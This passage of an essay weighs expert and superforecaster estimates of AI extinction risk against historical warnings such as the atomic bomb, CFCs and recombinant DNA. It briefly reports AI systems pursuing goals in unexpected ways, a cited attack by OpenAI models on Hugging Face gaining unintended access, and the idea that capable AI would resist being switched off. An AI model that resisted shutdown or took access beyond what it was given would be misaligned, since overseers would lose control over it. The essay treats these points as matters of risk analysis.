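The published dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement calls, as Adamczewski explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024). For example, Alexander reports that the 2016 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel by 2046, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, gives 2059 for the same survey. Zhang's team also surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2019, and those respondents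 said 2034. Their median probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 2%, compared with 5% in ESPAI.

### What a wrong date implies about the risk

Researchers whose forecasts about mathematics were off by 24 years may be just as wrong about extinction, but that error does not show whether they overestimate or underestimate the risk. People who underestimate how soon a technology will work might underestimate its dangers because they have not thought about it enough, or overestimate them because they imagine it arriving in a world that has had no time to adapt.

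The effect that faster progress should have on a risk estimate depends on the period the estimate covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher in 2023 thought human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2033 and a 70% chance by 2100, and a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe soon after it arrived. After seeing the results of 2026, she raises the first two figures to 50% and 95%. Her estimate of the risk by 2100 rises only from 3.5% to about 4.8%, but her estimate of the risk by 2033 rises fivefold, from 0.5% to 2.5%.

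She might also change the 5%. If AI arrives sooner, researchers have less time to learn how to control it, which is a reason to raise the figure. But AI has now done things that many people expected only from a superhuman intelligence, and no catastrophe has followed. Someone who thought an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis could probably also escape human control should now think the two abilities are less closely linked. A system can be very good at mathematics, where a computer can check every step of its training exercises, and still be unreliable at running a business for a year.

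The forecasting record most weakens the argument that powerful AI is too far away to matter, because sceptics who made that argument relied on the forecasts that have failed.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

If AI researchers are poor forecasters, the obvious alternative is to ask people who forecast well. Tetlock coined the term "superforecasters" for people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts on short-term questions, such as whether a government will fall within the year. The Forecasting Research Institute, which he helped to found, brought superforecasters and specialists together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part between June and October 2022, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

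Participants first made forecasts alone. Next, they discussed these forecasts in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The organisers could not pay a prize in 2100 for a correct forecast of extinction, so for distant questions they partly rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The full report, by Ezra Karger and colleagues, breaks these estimates down by cause, and the expert estimates for each cause come from specialists in it.

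| Cause of human extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts' estimates were about eight times the superforecasters' for AI, seven times for nuclear war and a hundred times for engineered pathogens. So AI specialists are not the only ones who fear their own subject more than generalists do. This may be because people who already worry about a danger choose to work on it, as happens in AI safety, or because specialists know of ways to cause disaster that generalists have not considered.

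Specialists in other catastrophes agreed more with the AI experts than with the superforecasters. In the tournament figures that Grace and colleagues quote, nuclear and biological specialists put the chance of extinction from AI at 2%, and people who study existential risk in general put it at 4.75%. However, these groups were not independent. About four in ten of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with about one in ten superforecasters.

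The superforecasters' answers pose a problem for the concreteness objection. They were far less worried than the experts, but they still thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They reversed the order for a smaller disaster that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, giving nuclear war a 4% chance and AI about 2%. This makes sense because nuclear war is a proven way to kill enormous numbers of people, but some would probably survive in remote places, whereas a hostile AI could keep looking for them. The objection ranks nuclear war first among the three dangers, which fits the chance of a terrible century but may not fit the chance of extinction.

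After four months of discussion, the two groups disagreed about AI almost as much as before. Perhaps neither had arguments good enough to persuade the other. The superforecasters also had little reason to study AI in depth for a question that nobody would score in their lifetime.

### Who was more accurate by 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The AI questions covered scores on three language-model tests (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY) and the date AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

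| Result | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual result between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Together, the four results are not much stronger evidence for trusting the experts than any one of them alone, because all four came from the same surprise, which was that language models improved quickly. If the results were independent, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence.

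The experts were further off than the superforecasters on climate technology. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.6 million. The median superforecaster was also closer on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which stayed high. The superforecasters tended to expect little change, which made their forecasts more accurate on climate technology but less accurate on AI.

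Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal. This somewhat supports using ESPAI's median rather than any one researcher's figure, although a median cannot remove an error that everyone shares.

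The organisers looked for a link between how well participants forecast the near future and what they expected in the distant future, but found none. The most accurate quarter of participants were not clearly more or less worried about extinction than the least accurate quarter. A good short-term record is therefore not yet a reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38%, and the experts' better guesses about AI tests are only a weak reason to prefer 3%. More questions come due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

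### What the two sides disagreed about

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to find out why the groups were so far apart. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and asked them to look together for the source of their disagreement, a method called adversarial collaboration. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the sceptics as nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The concerned group were all subject experts, and many came through the funder, Open Philanthropy, or through the effective altruism movement.

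After eight weeks of reading and argument, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither side had moved much. By the end, each side could describe the other's arguments, so misunderstanding cannot explain most of the gap. Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90% chance that it would outperform people at most economically valuable thinking by 2100.

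Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. The two sides made similar predictions for the next few years, so little that is likely to happen in that time would show which was right.

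Much of the gap came from assumptions people held before they thought about AI. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has adapted to every previous technology, so they wanted strong evidence before believing in a catastrophe within 80 years. The concerned group started from the arrival of something more intelligent than people, for which they thought history was a poor guide, and asked what would stop it from taking over. The concreteness objection rests on the sceptics' starting point. Past experience is the natural place to begin, but how much it should count depends on how similar AI is to earlier technologies, which the two sides dispute.

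The gap nearly closed when the question covered the next thousand years and included a collapse in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics' median was then 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. The sceptics evidently thought AI could go very badly, but they expected it to take much longer and people to have many chances to correct course.

### Whether knowledge raises concern

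Some researchers may be unworried because they have never studied the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics, about their beliefs and their familiarity with four technical terms from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal.

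Although 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Those least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned. Scalable oversight, for example, refers to methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors. Among respondents who knew the term, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of those who didn't.

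Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. Someone who thinks an off switch solves the problem may never have heard the argument that a capable system would have a reason to stop people from switching it off. If so, the opinions of researchers who have not studied the question should count for less, and the median from ESPAI, which surveyed many such researchers, may be too low.

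People may instead study AI safety because they are already worried, which may also be true of the ESPAI respondents who had thought most about AI. Worried people also meet others who use AI safety terms. One of Field's terms, "coherent extrapolated volition", was coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and few people come across it outside the AI safety community. Similarly, people who can define "transubstantiation" are probably more likely than others to be Catholic, but that does not show that learning the word makes people believe the doctrine.

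Field's survey also included a small experiment in which participants read one of four randomly chosen texts. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. If ignorance of the arguments were the main reason for scepticism, the warnings should have raised concern noticeably more than the magazine article did. Any differences were too small to distinguish from chance. But reading for five minutes or less is a weak test of what years of study would do, and only 87 people got far enough to be included.

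The link between familiarity and concern was weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Some of that correlation may come from the ten or so professional safety researchers in the sample, most of whom belonged to the fellowship programme that paid for the survey. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and Field acknowledges that those interested in safety may have been keener to reply.

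The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. A sceptic could argue from this that knowledge of real systems reduces fear, but that argument has the same weakness as the opposite one.

Field found that opinions formed two clusters. One saw AI as a tool that its users can control, thought the risks were overstated and wanted powerful AI soon. The other saw future AI as an agent with its own drives and wanted to wait. One participant with a view like the first cluster's wrote that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Other participants accepted that AI was dangerous but worried about unethical companies, or about fake news and inequality slowly weakening society. Researchers who picture such different things when they read "AI" will give different probabilities of catastrophe even if they agree on every experimental result.

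### The dissenters' reasons

Yann LeCun is the most prominent researcher who sees AI as controllable. Field reports that LeCun puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at less than 1%, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%.

LeCun has given two main reasons for doubting the risk. He argues that today's language models, which learn mostly from text, do not understand the physical world and cannot plan as people and animals do, so human-level AI will need a different design. He thinks trying to make such AI safe before anyone has that design is like trying to regulate jet airliners in 1925. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. In his view, humans have that desire because they evolved as a social species, and machines will have only the goals and limits that engineers give them.

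The mathematical results of 2026 count against a strong version of the first argument, since a system that finds a proof of the Riemann hypothesis must be able to plan in some sense. But they do not refute a weaker version about the physical world. LeCun also has a commercial interest in the question, because he left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company building the kind of AI he thinks will replace language models.

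LeCun's second argument, that AI need not desire power, does not depend on how fast AI improves. The usual reply, known as instrumental convergence, is that a machine could seek power without desiring it for its own sake, because power would help it reach some other goal. LeCun responds that engineers can build in firm limits and improve them through trial and error, as they did with aircraft. The disagreement is then about whether engineers will get enough trials. Aircraft designers learned from crashes that killed only the people on board. LeCun expects early AI failures to be similarly limited, while Hinton and Bengio fear that one of them might not be.

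Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the reply to the extinction statement on the day it was released, set out the sceptical view more fully with Sayash Kapoor in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Both are computer scientists at Princeton. They consider AI important and compare it with electricity. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially in hospitals, courts and other places where mistakes can do serious harm, however quickly the models improve in the laboratory.

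Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. An extremely intelligent AI may be unable to do much harm if its owners do not give it access to bank accounts, weapons or other computers. Companies already use permissions, audits and automatic cut-offs to limit what employees and software can do, and Narayanan and Kapoor think similar measures will work for AI. They would rather make society better at withstanding failures than restrict who can build AI, which would concentrate the technology in a few hands.

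The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does little to weaken this account, because a theorem is a laboratory result that gives an AI no access to anything. The cyberattack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face is a bigger problem for the account, because the attack shows that an AI can obtain access nobody meant to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the company survived and that people can now improve their defences. Their argument is weakest on competition, because the slow and careful adoption they describe might not last if firms that give AI more access earn more money.

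The two authors also criticise putting a probability on extinction. They argue that a reliable probability needs either a record of similar events, as insurers have for car accidents, or a well-tested theory, as astronomers have for asteroids. AI extinction has neither, so they think the estimates only express feelings as numbers and that governments should not base policy on them. This is a good objection to treating 5% as a measurement. But a minister who refuses to use any number still has to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk, and that decision implies some view of how likely the danger is.

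Governments have asked experts from both camps to describe what they agree on. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026, is the work of more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies. It states that experts differ widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI, and that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed for this to happen, though their relevant abilities were improving. Bengio, who chairs the report, would hardly have approved that wording if he wanted to present his own fear as the consensus, so the disagreement is very probably real.

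### How the climate consensus differs

AI researchers agree much less about catastrophic risk than climate scientists do about the human causes of warming, although people who want governments to act on AI sometimes compare expert concern about it with the consensus on climate change. In a survey published in 2009 by Peter Doran and Maggie Kendall Zimmerman, 75 of the 77 climate scientists who published most actively in their field said that human activity was a significant cause of rising temperatures. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, and 64% disagreed.

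The climate scientists were also answering a different question, since they were explaining a rise in temperature that thermometers had already recorded. If asked for the probability that climate change would end civilisation, they would probably also give widely varying answers.

The larger difference is in the evidence that produced the agreement. Physicists have measured in the laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs heat. The theory also predicts, for example, that the upper atmosphere should cool while the surface warms, which would not happen if the sun were causing the warming. Satellites and balloons have confirmed this prediction. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007, and 14 matched what happened after the team adjusted for actual emissions. Someone who distrusts climate scientists can therefore check their record,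 which is much better than ESPAI's.

AI researchers have no tested theory that connects the behaviour of present systems to human extinction. They do have experimental evidence for some of the steps in between, and they agree more about those. In the 2023 ESPAI, 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that some leading AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which researchers have already seen systems do many times. Of the ten other traits the survey asked about, only "take actions to attain power" had a median answer below an even chance. Carlsmith's argument depends on that behaviour.

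## Expert warnings given before any harm had occurred

Under the concreteness objection, AI ranks below nuclear war and pandemics because it has not killed people on a large scale. Nuclear weapons hadn't either until August 1945, although some physicists had worried about them for years. One way to test the objection is to look at earlier experts who warned of harm nobody had yet seen.

### The atomic bomb

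In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading authority on the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The remark irritated the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who soon thought of a way to do it. If a neutron split an atom and this released two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would grow exponentially. Szilard patented the idea in secret in 1934, without knowing which element would work.

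In January 1939, chemists in Berlin published the first evidence that uranium atoms can split. That spring, Leo Szilard and a French team separately found that uranium gives off more neutrons than it absorbs. Niels Bohr still doubted that anyone could separate enough of the rare form of uranium needed for a bomb, and Enrico Fermi had thought even a chain reaction unlikely. On 2 August, Albert Einstein signed a letter that Szilard had drafted, warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. The letter was cautious and suggested that the bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry.

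The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarizes Katja Grace's research for the institute, credits Szilard with several correct predictions, including that a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful than existing ones. Roosevelt set up a committee, but Grace found that it does not appear to have caused the later acceleration of American work.

A calculation by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, probably had more effect. In March 1940 they worked out how much of the rare form of uranium a bomb would need. Their answer of about a pound was far too low, but they were right that an aircraft could carry the bomb. Their memorandum led to a British study that helped persuade the United States to build an atomic bomb. Einstein's name got Szilard a hearing, but governments committed large sums only after they had a calculation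 that other physicists could check.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what happened to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift into the stratosphere. Ultraviolet light breaks them apart there and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone, the gas that protects life from most of that light:

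Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Each cycle leaves the chlorine atom free to start another, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland calculated that if production continued, CFCs would eventually destroy about a tenth of the ozone layer.

Nobody had observed any ozone loss. The chemical industry called the theory unproven, and DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making them if reputable evidence showed they were dangerous. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued and official concern faded. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, but by 1984 its estimate was only 2% to 4%.

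In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than 30%. No model had predicted a hole there. Susan Solomon and colleagues worked out that clouds that form in extreme cold speed up the release of active chlorine, and later measurements confirmed this. Molina and Rowland had been right about the cause, but the damage came sooner and was far worse than official forecasts had predicted.

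Governments agreed in 1987 to phase down CFCs. Because the gases stay in the air for decades, scientists don't expect the ozone hole to recover fully until the 2060s. A government that refused to treat CFCs as a priority until it saw damage would have waited eleven years after the warning, while the gases built up.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, phoned him to object. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition" (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg postponed the experiment. Within two years, other researchers had made it easy to join DNA from almost any two organisms.

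In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One could have given bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Scientists complied, and in February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume under strict safety rules. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, admits that they had few data. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, signed the letter but soon changed his mind. He voted against the final document, as did Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, and Stanley Cohen, one of the inventors of the technique.

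The sceptics were right. Berg writes that biologists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments, and that nobody has documented a public health hazard from the technology. Some reassuring evidence was available before the letter. Attendees at a 1973 meeting on tumour viruses heard that cancer rates showed no sign of change among the millions of people who had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40.

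Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, points out that the scientists who urged caution may not have thought disaster was more likely than not, so their caution was not necessarily a mistake. But people who put the risk lower still made the better forecast.

### Mass famine

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who specialised in butterflies, wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) with Anne Ehrlich. It predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. A year earlier, William and Paul Paddock had argued in *Famine 1975!* that the United States would soon have to choose which hungry countries to save.

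Unlike the other warnings, the warning of mass famine had many precedents. A famine in China had killed tens of millions of people less than a decade earlier. Anyone who ranked dangers by whether they had already happened would have put mass famine far above damage to the ozone layer.

Ehrlich was right that the population was growing quickly but wrong about harvests. Plant breeders had already developed wheat with much higher yields, and India's wheat crop grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Famines in the 1970s killed many people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere, but far fewer than he had predicted. He can't claim that his warning prevented the deaths, because he had written that no emergency programme could.

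The economist Julian Simon thought people would respond to scarcity by finding new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 he bet Ehrlich that raw materials would not become more expensive. Ehrlich chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and all five were cheaper by 1990 after adjusting for inflation. Simon was partly lucky, since Ehrlich would have won in many other decades, but he had noticed that Ehrlich's forecast left out how people would adapt. Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists failed for a similar reason. He understood the technology better than he understood the people who would adapt to it.

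### Mirror life

In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, by Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), 38 scientists in all, warned against creating mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. The amino acids in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of gloves, but life builds its proteins from only one of them. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of these and all its other handed molecules. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that such an organism might be possible within 10 to 30 years, and that many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants might not work against it. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would have the reverse of the shapes they recognise.

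The group published its reasoning in a 299-page technical report, according to Zimmer (2024). Some of its 38 members had spent years working towards the technology. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to make a mirror cell but had "changed track" the year before, Common Dreams reported. Some researchers who make mirror-image molecules, which may be useful as drugs, reply that a whole mirror organism is too distant a prospect to justify restricting their work.

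It is too early to judge whether this warning is right, but immunologists can test parts of it without a mirror bacterium, by making individual mirror proteins and measuring how well immune cells respond to them.

### What separates the accurate warnings from the others

When these warnings were new, a reader could have judged them by asking whether the experts stated a mechanism, whether others could check it by calculation or experiment, and whether people with no stake in the matter agreed.

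| Warning | Mechanism | What others could check at the time | Agreement from people with no stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1939 | Chain reaction in uranium | Number of neutrons released | Physicists in rival countries reached similar conclusions | Correct |
| CFCs, 1974 | Chlorine destroys ozone | Reaction rates in the laboratory | Broad, including the National Academy of Sciences | Correct, but harm underestimated |
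| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Gut bacteria acquire dangerous genes | Very little | Divided, though those who warned were restricting their own work | No harm found |
| Mass famine, 1968 | Population outgrows food supply | Population growth and crop yields | Divided | Wrong |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | Immune defences fail to recognise them | Immune response to mirror proteins | Divided, though some who warned gave up their own research | Unknown |

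All five warnings described a mechanism, including the two that proved wrong, so a mechanism is not enough to make a warning reliable. Nor is the experts' willingness to give up their own work, since the biologists who stopped their experiments in 1974 were mistaken about the danger. The clearest difference between the accurate and mistaken warnings is in what others could check. Chemists could measure how fast chlorine reacts with ozone, whereas biologists in 1974 had almost no data on whether altered gut bacteria would survive or spread. Ehrlich's population figures were sound, but anyone could see from the new wheat harvests that yields were rising. Five cases are too few to prove a rule, and a different selection might suggest another one.

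AI warnings specify a mechanism only moderately well. The 2023 extinction statement gives none, but many of its signatories have described one elsewhere, in which a very capable system seeks power to reach goals that nobody intended. This mechanism is less exact than a chemical reaction. It also includes a prediction about how companies and governments would respond, which is the kind of prediction Ehrlich got wrong.

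The warnings about AI can be checked only in part. Like the neutron measurements of 1939, the unintended behaviour that researchers have seen in AI systems and the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face each confirm that one step in a longer argument is possible. Frisch and Peierls could use such measurements to calculate roughly what a bomb would need, but nobody can calculate the probability of extinction from a model's behaviour in tests. When Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk, he multiplied six probabilities that were his own judgements.

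Warnings about AI now have much stronger support from people with no stake in the matter. Grace judged in 2015 that eminent scientists had supported worries about recombinant DNA more strongly than worries about AI, and that AI researchers rarely led action on AI risk. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have since made that judgment out of date. Many professors with no AI company to promote share their concern, but others do not. The superforecasters, who had little to gain either way, put the chance of extinction from AI this century well below 1%.

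The earlier case most like AI today is recombinant DNA in 1974, because leading researchers are warning about their own field, equally distinguished colleagues disagree, and the decisive evidence is missing. The comparison is a reason for worried readers to be less confident, but not a reason for complacency. Biologists could settle the question by studying weakened bacteria in sealed laboratories, and they relaxed the rules as the results came in. AI researchers can test today's systems in a similar way, but the systems they fear most would be more capable than those and might behave differently.

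### Why a list of famous warnings gives no base rate

Knowing how often expert warnings of unseen dangers come true (the base rate) would give a listener a starting point before they looked at the details of a new warning. Two of the four cases above with known results were accurate, but this doesn't establish the base rate, because all of the cases were chosen for being well known.

Memory can distort how often expert warnings seem to have been right. Suppose experts give 200 warnings and 20 of them are right. People remember 18 of the accurate warnings, because harm followed, but only 12 of the 180 false ones. A historian who works from memory will then find that 60% of warnings were right, when the true figure is 10%. Memory can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a spectacularly wrong prediction makes a good story. A warning can even become famous for reasons that have little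 to do with its accuracy. The harm feared at Asilomar never occurred, but *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) describes the meeting as "near-mythic" because scientists regulated themselves there.

A better method is to start from a list compiled before the results were known. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how the sociologist Allan Mazur came close to this. He took 31 public controversies over the health risks of technology, dating from 1948 to 1971, from a book published in 1977 and checked the warnings against what scientists had learned since. Eighteen of the 31 warnings (58%) were valid. But the book covered only warnings that had become controversies, so 58% is not the base rate for all warnings, and none of the 31 was about human extinction.

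Mazur also looked for signs that could have helped people at the time tell true warnings from false ones. Warnings that reached the press from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they came when the news was not already full of other health scares. Those that scientists or journalists had worked hard to publicise were true about as often as the rest. The 2023 statement only partly meets these standards. Its signatories included many leading scientists, but an advocacy group organised it and released it two months after the pause letter, when the news was already full of stories about AI. Mazur would not have treated these signs as conclusive. Rachel Carson, for example, was writing as a journalist and private citizen when she warned about the pesticide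 DDT in *Silent Spring*.

Other counts have given very different results. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and accepted only four as false alarms. About a third turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Because the list contained only alleged false alarms, it can't show what share of all warnings are false. It also excluded scares that had not led to regulation, such as the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism.

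One of their four examples is the American swine flu scare of 1976. The virus seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, so officials could cite a precedent, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, but some people died as a result of the vaccination campaign. Like Ehrlich's famines, this was a false alarm about a kind of disaster that had happened before.

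Few past cases resemble AI closely enough to be of much help. In its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), AI Impacts looked for people who had acted on a problem at least a decade in advance, without experience of anything similar. It examined 20 cases and judged only six promising enough to research further.

A danger that people have prevented can also look exactly like one that never existed. If governments had banned all CFCs in 1975, the ozone hole might never have formed, and the warning might now appear in books about needless panics. Acid rain does appear in such books, although Hansen and Tickner cite American government research that found damage to mountain forests.

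Later evidence can sometimes show whether harm failed to appear because the danger was small or because precautions prevented it. After biologists relaxed the rules on recombinant DNA, they did far more experiments and the harm still did not appear, which suggests that the original danger was very small. For ozone, scientists can use tested chemistry to estimate what would have happened without the ban. A NASA-led team calculated in 2009 that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065.

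Neither method would work well for AI. If companies slow down and no catastrophe follows, supporters will say the slowdown worked, and critics will say there was never any danger. Neither side could prove its claim without a tested model of what would have happened without the slowdown. Removing the precautions to find out would be reckless if the warning might be right.

### What Hiroshima and past pandemics demonstrate

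People who raise the concreteness objection describe nuclear war and pandemics as demonstrated dangers. The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed perhaps 50 million, a little under 3% of everyone alive. These events prove that nuclear weapons and diseases can cause mass death, but no disaster short of extinction could prove that either can kill everyone.

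The belief that nuclear war might end humanity depends mainly on the theory of nuclear winter. In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues used a computer model to estimate the effects of burning cities sending huge amounts of soot into the upper atmosphere. They estimated that the soot would block sunlight for months, temperatures inland would fall far below freezing, and crops would fail. Experts can check much of the physics against volcanic eruptions, which have cooled the Earth in a similar way. But nobody has observed a hundred cities burning at once, so researchers have to estimate how much would burn and how much of the smoke would rise high enough to stay in the upper atmosphere.

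Those estimates have changed a lot. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more detailed model and found much milder cooling, which they compared to autumn instead of winter. When Iraqi forces set fire to Kuwait's oil wells in 1991, Sagan warned that the smoke might disrupt harvests in South Asia, but it stayed too low to do so. Newer models have revived the theory. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. That would still leave more than a billion alive, so predicting extinction requires further assumptions, such as that the survivors could not feed themselves or recover.

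Paul Ehrlich was one of the scientists who publicised nuclear winter, and he wrote a book about it with Sagan and two others in 1984. His failed famine forecasts are a reason to give his word less weight on this subject, but they are not evidence about how much soot a burning city produces.

Extinction by disease is just as speculative. Natural pandemics have always left survivors, so people who fear extinction usually have in mind an engineered pathogen that nobody is known to have made. People who believe that nuclear war, a pandemic or AI could end humanity are therefore all relying on models and expert judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, both specialists and superforecasters thought extinction from AI more likely than extinction from nuclear war.

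A defender of the objection can fairly reply that the 2023 statement lists pandemics and nuclear war only as "societal-scale risks". They are priorities because they could kill millions of people, which is clear without the theory of nuclear winter. This reading makes the objection much stronger, because the evidence on mass death is far better for nuclear weapons than for AI. Doctors have followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki for decades, and governments have tested nuclear weapons more than 2,000 times. Nine countries have over 12,000 warheads between them. Glaser (2025), in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies*, notes that the total is rising for the first time since the end of the Cold War.

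The case for nuclear winter is also better founded than the case for AI extinction. Nuclear winter researchers disagree about quantities that other scientists can try to measure, such as tonnes of soot, while AI experts still disagree about whether a superhuman system would seek power at all. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 study, describes potentially catastrophic AI risks as "unprecedented".

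A president could order a nuclear attack tonight with existing weapons, and hundreds of millions of people could die. To do as much damage by escaping human control, an AI system would need abilities that, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, no system had in February 2026.
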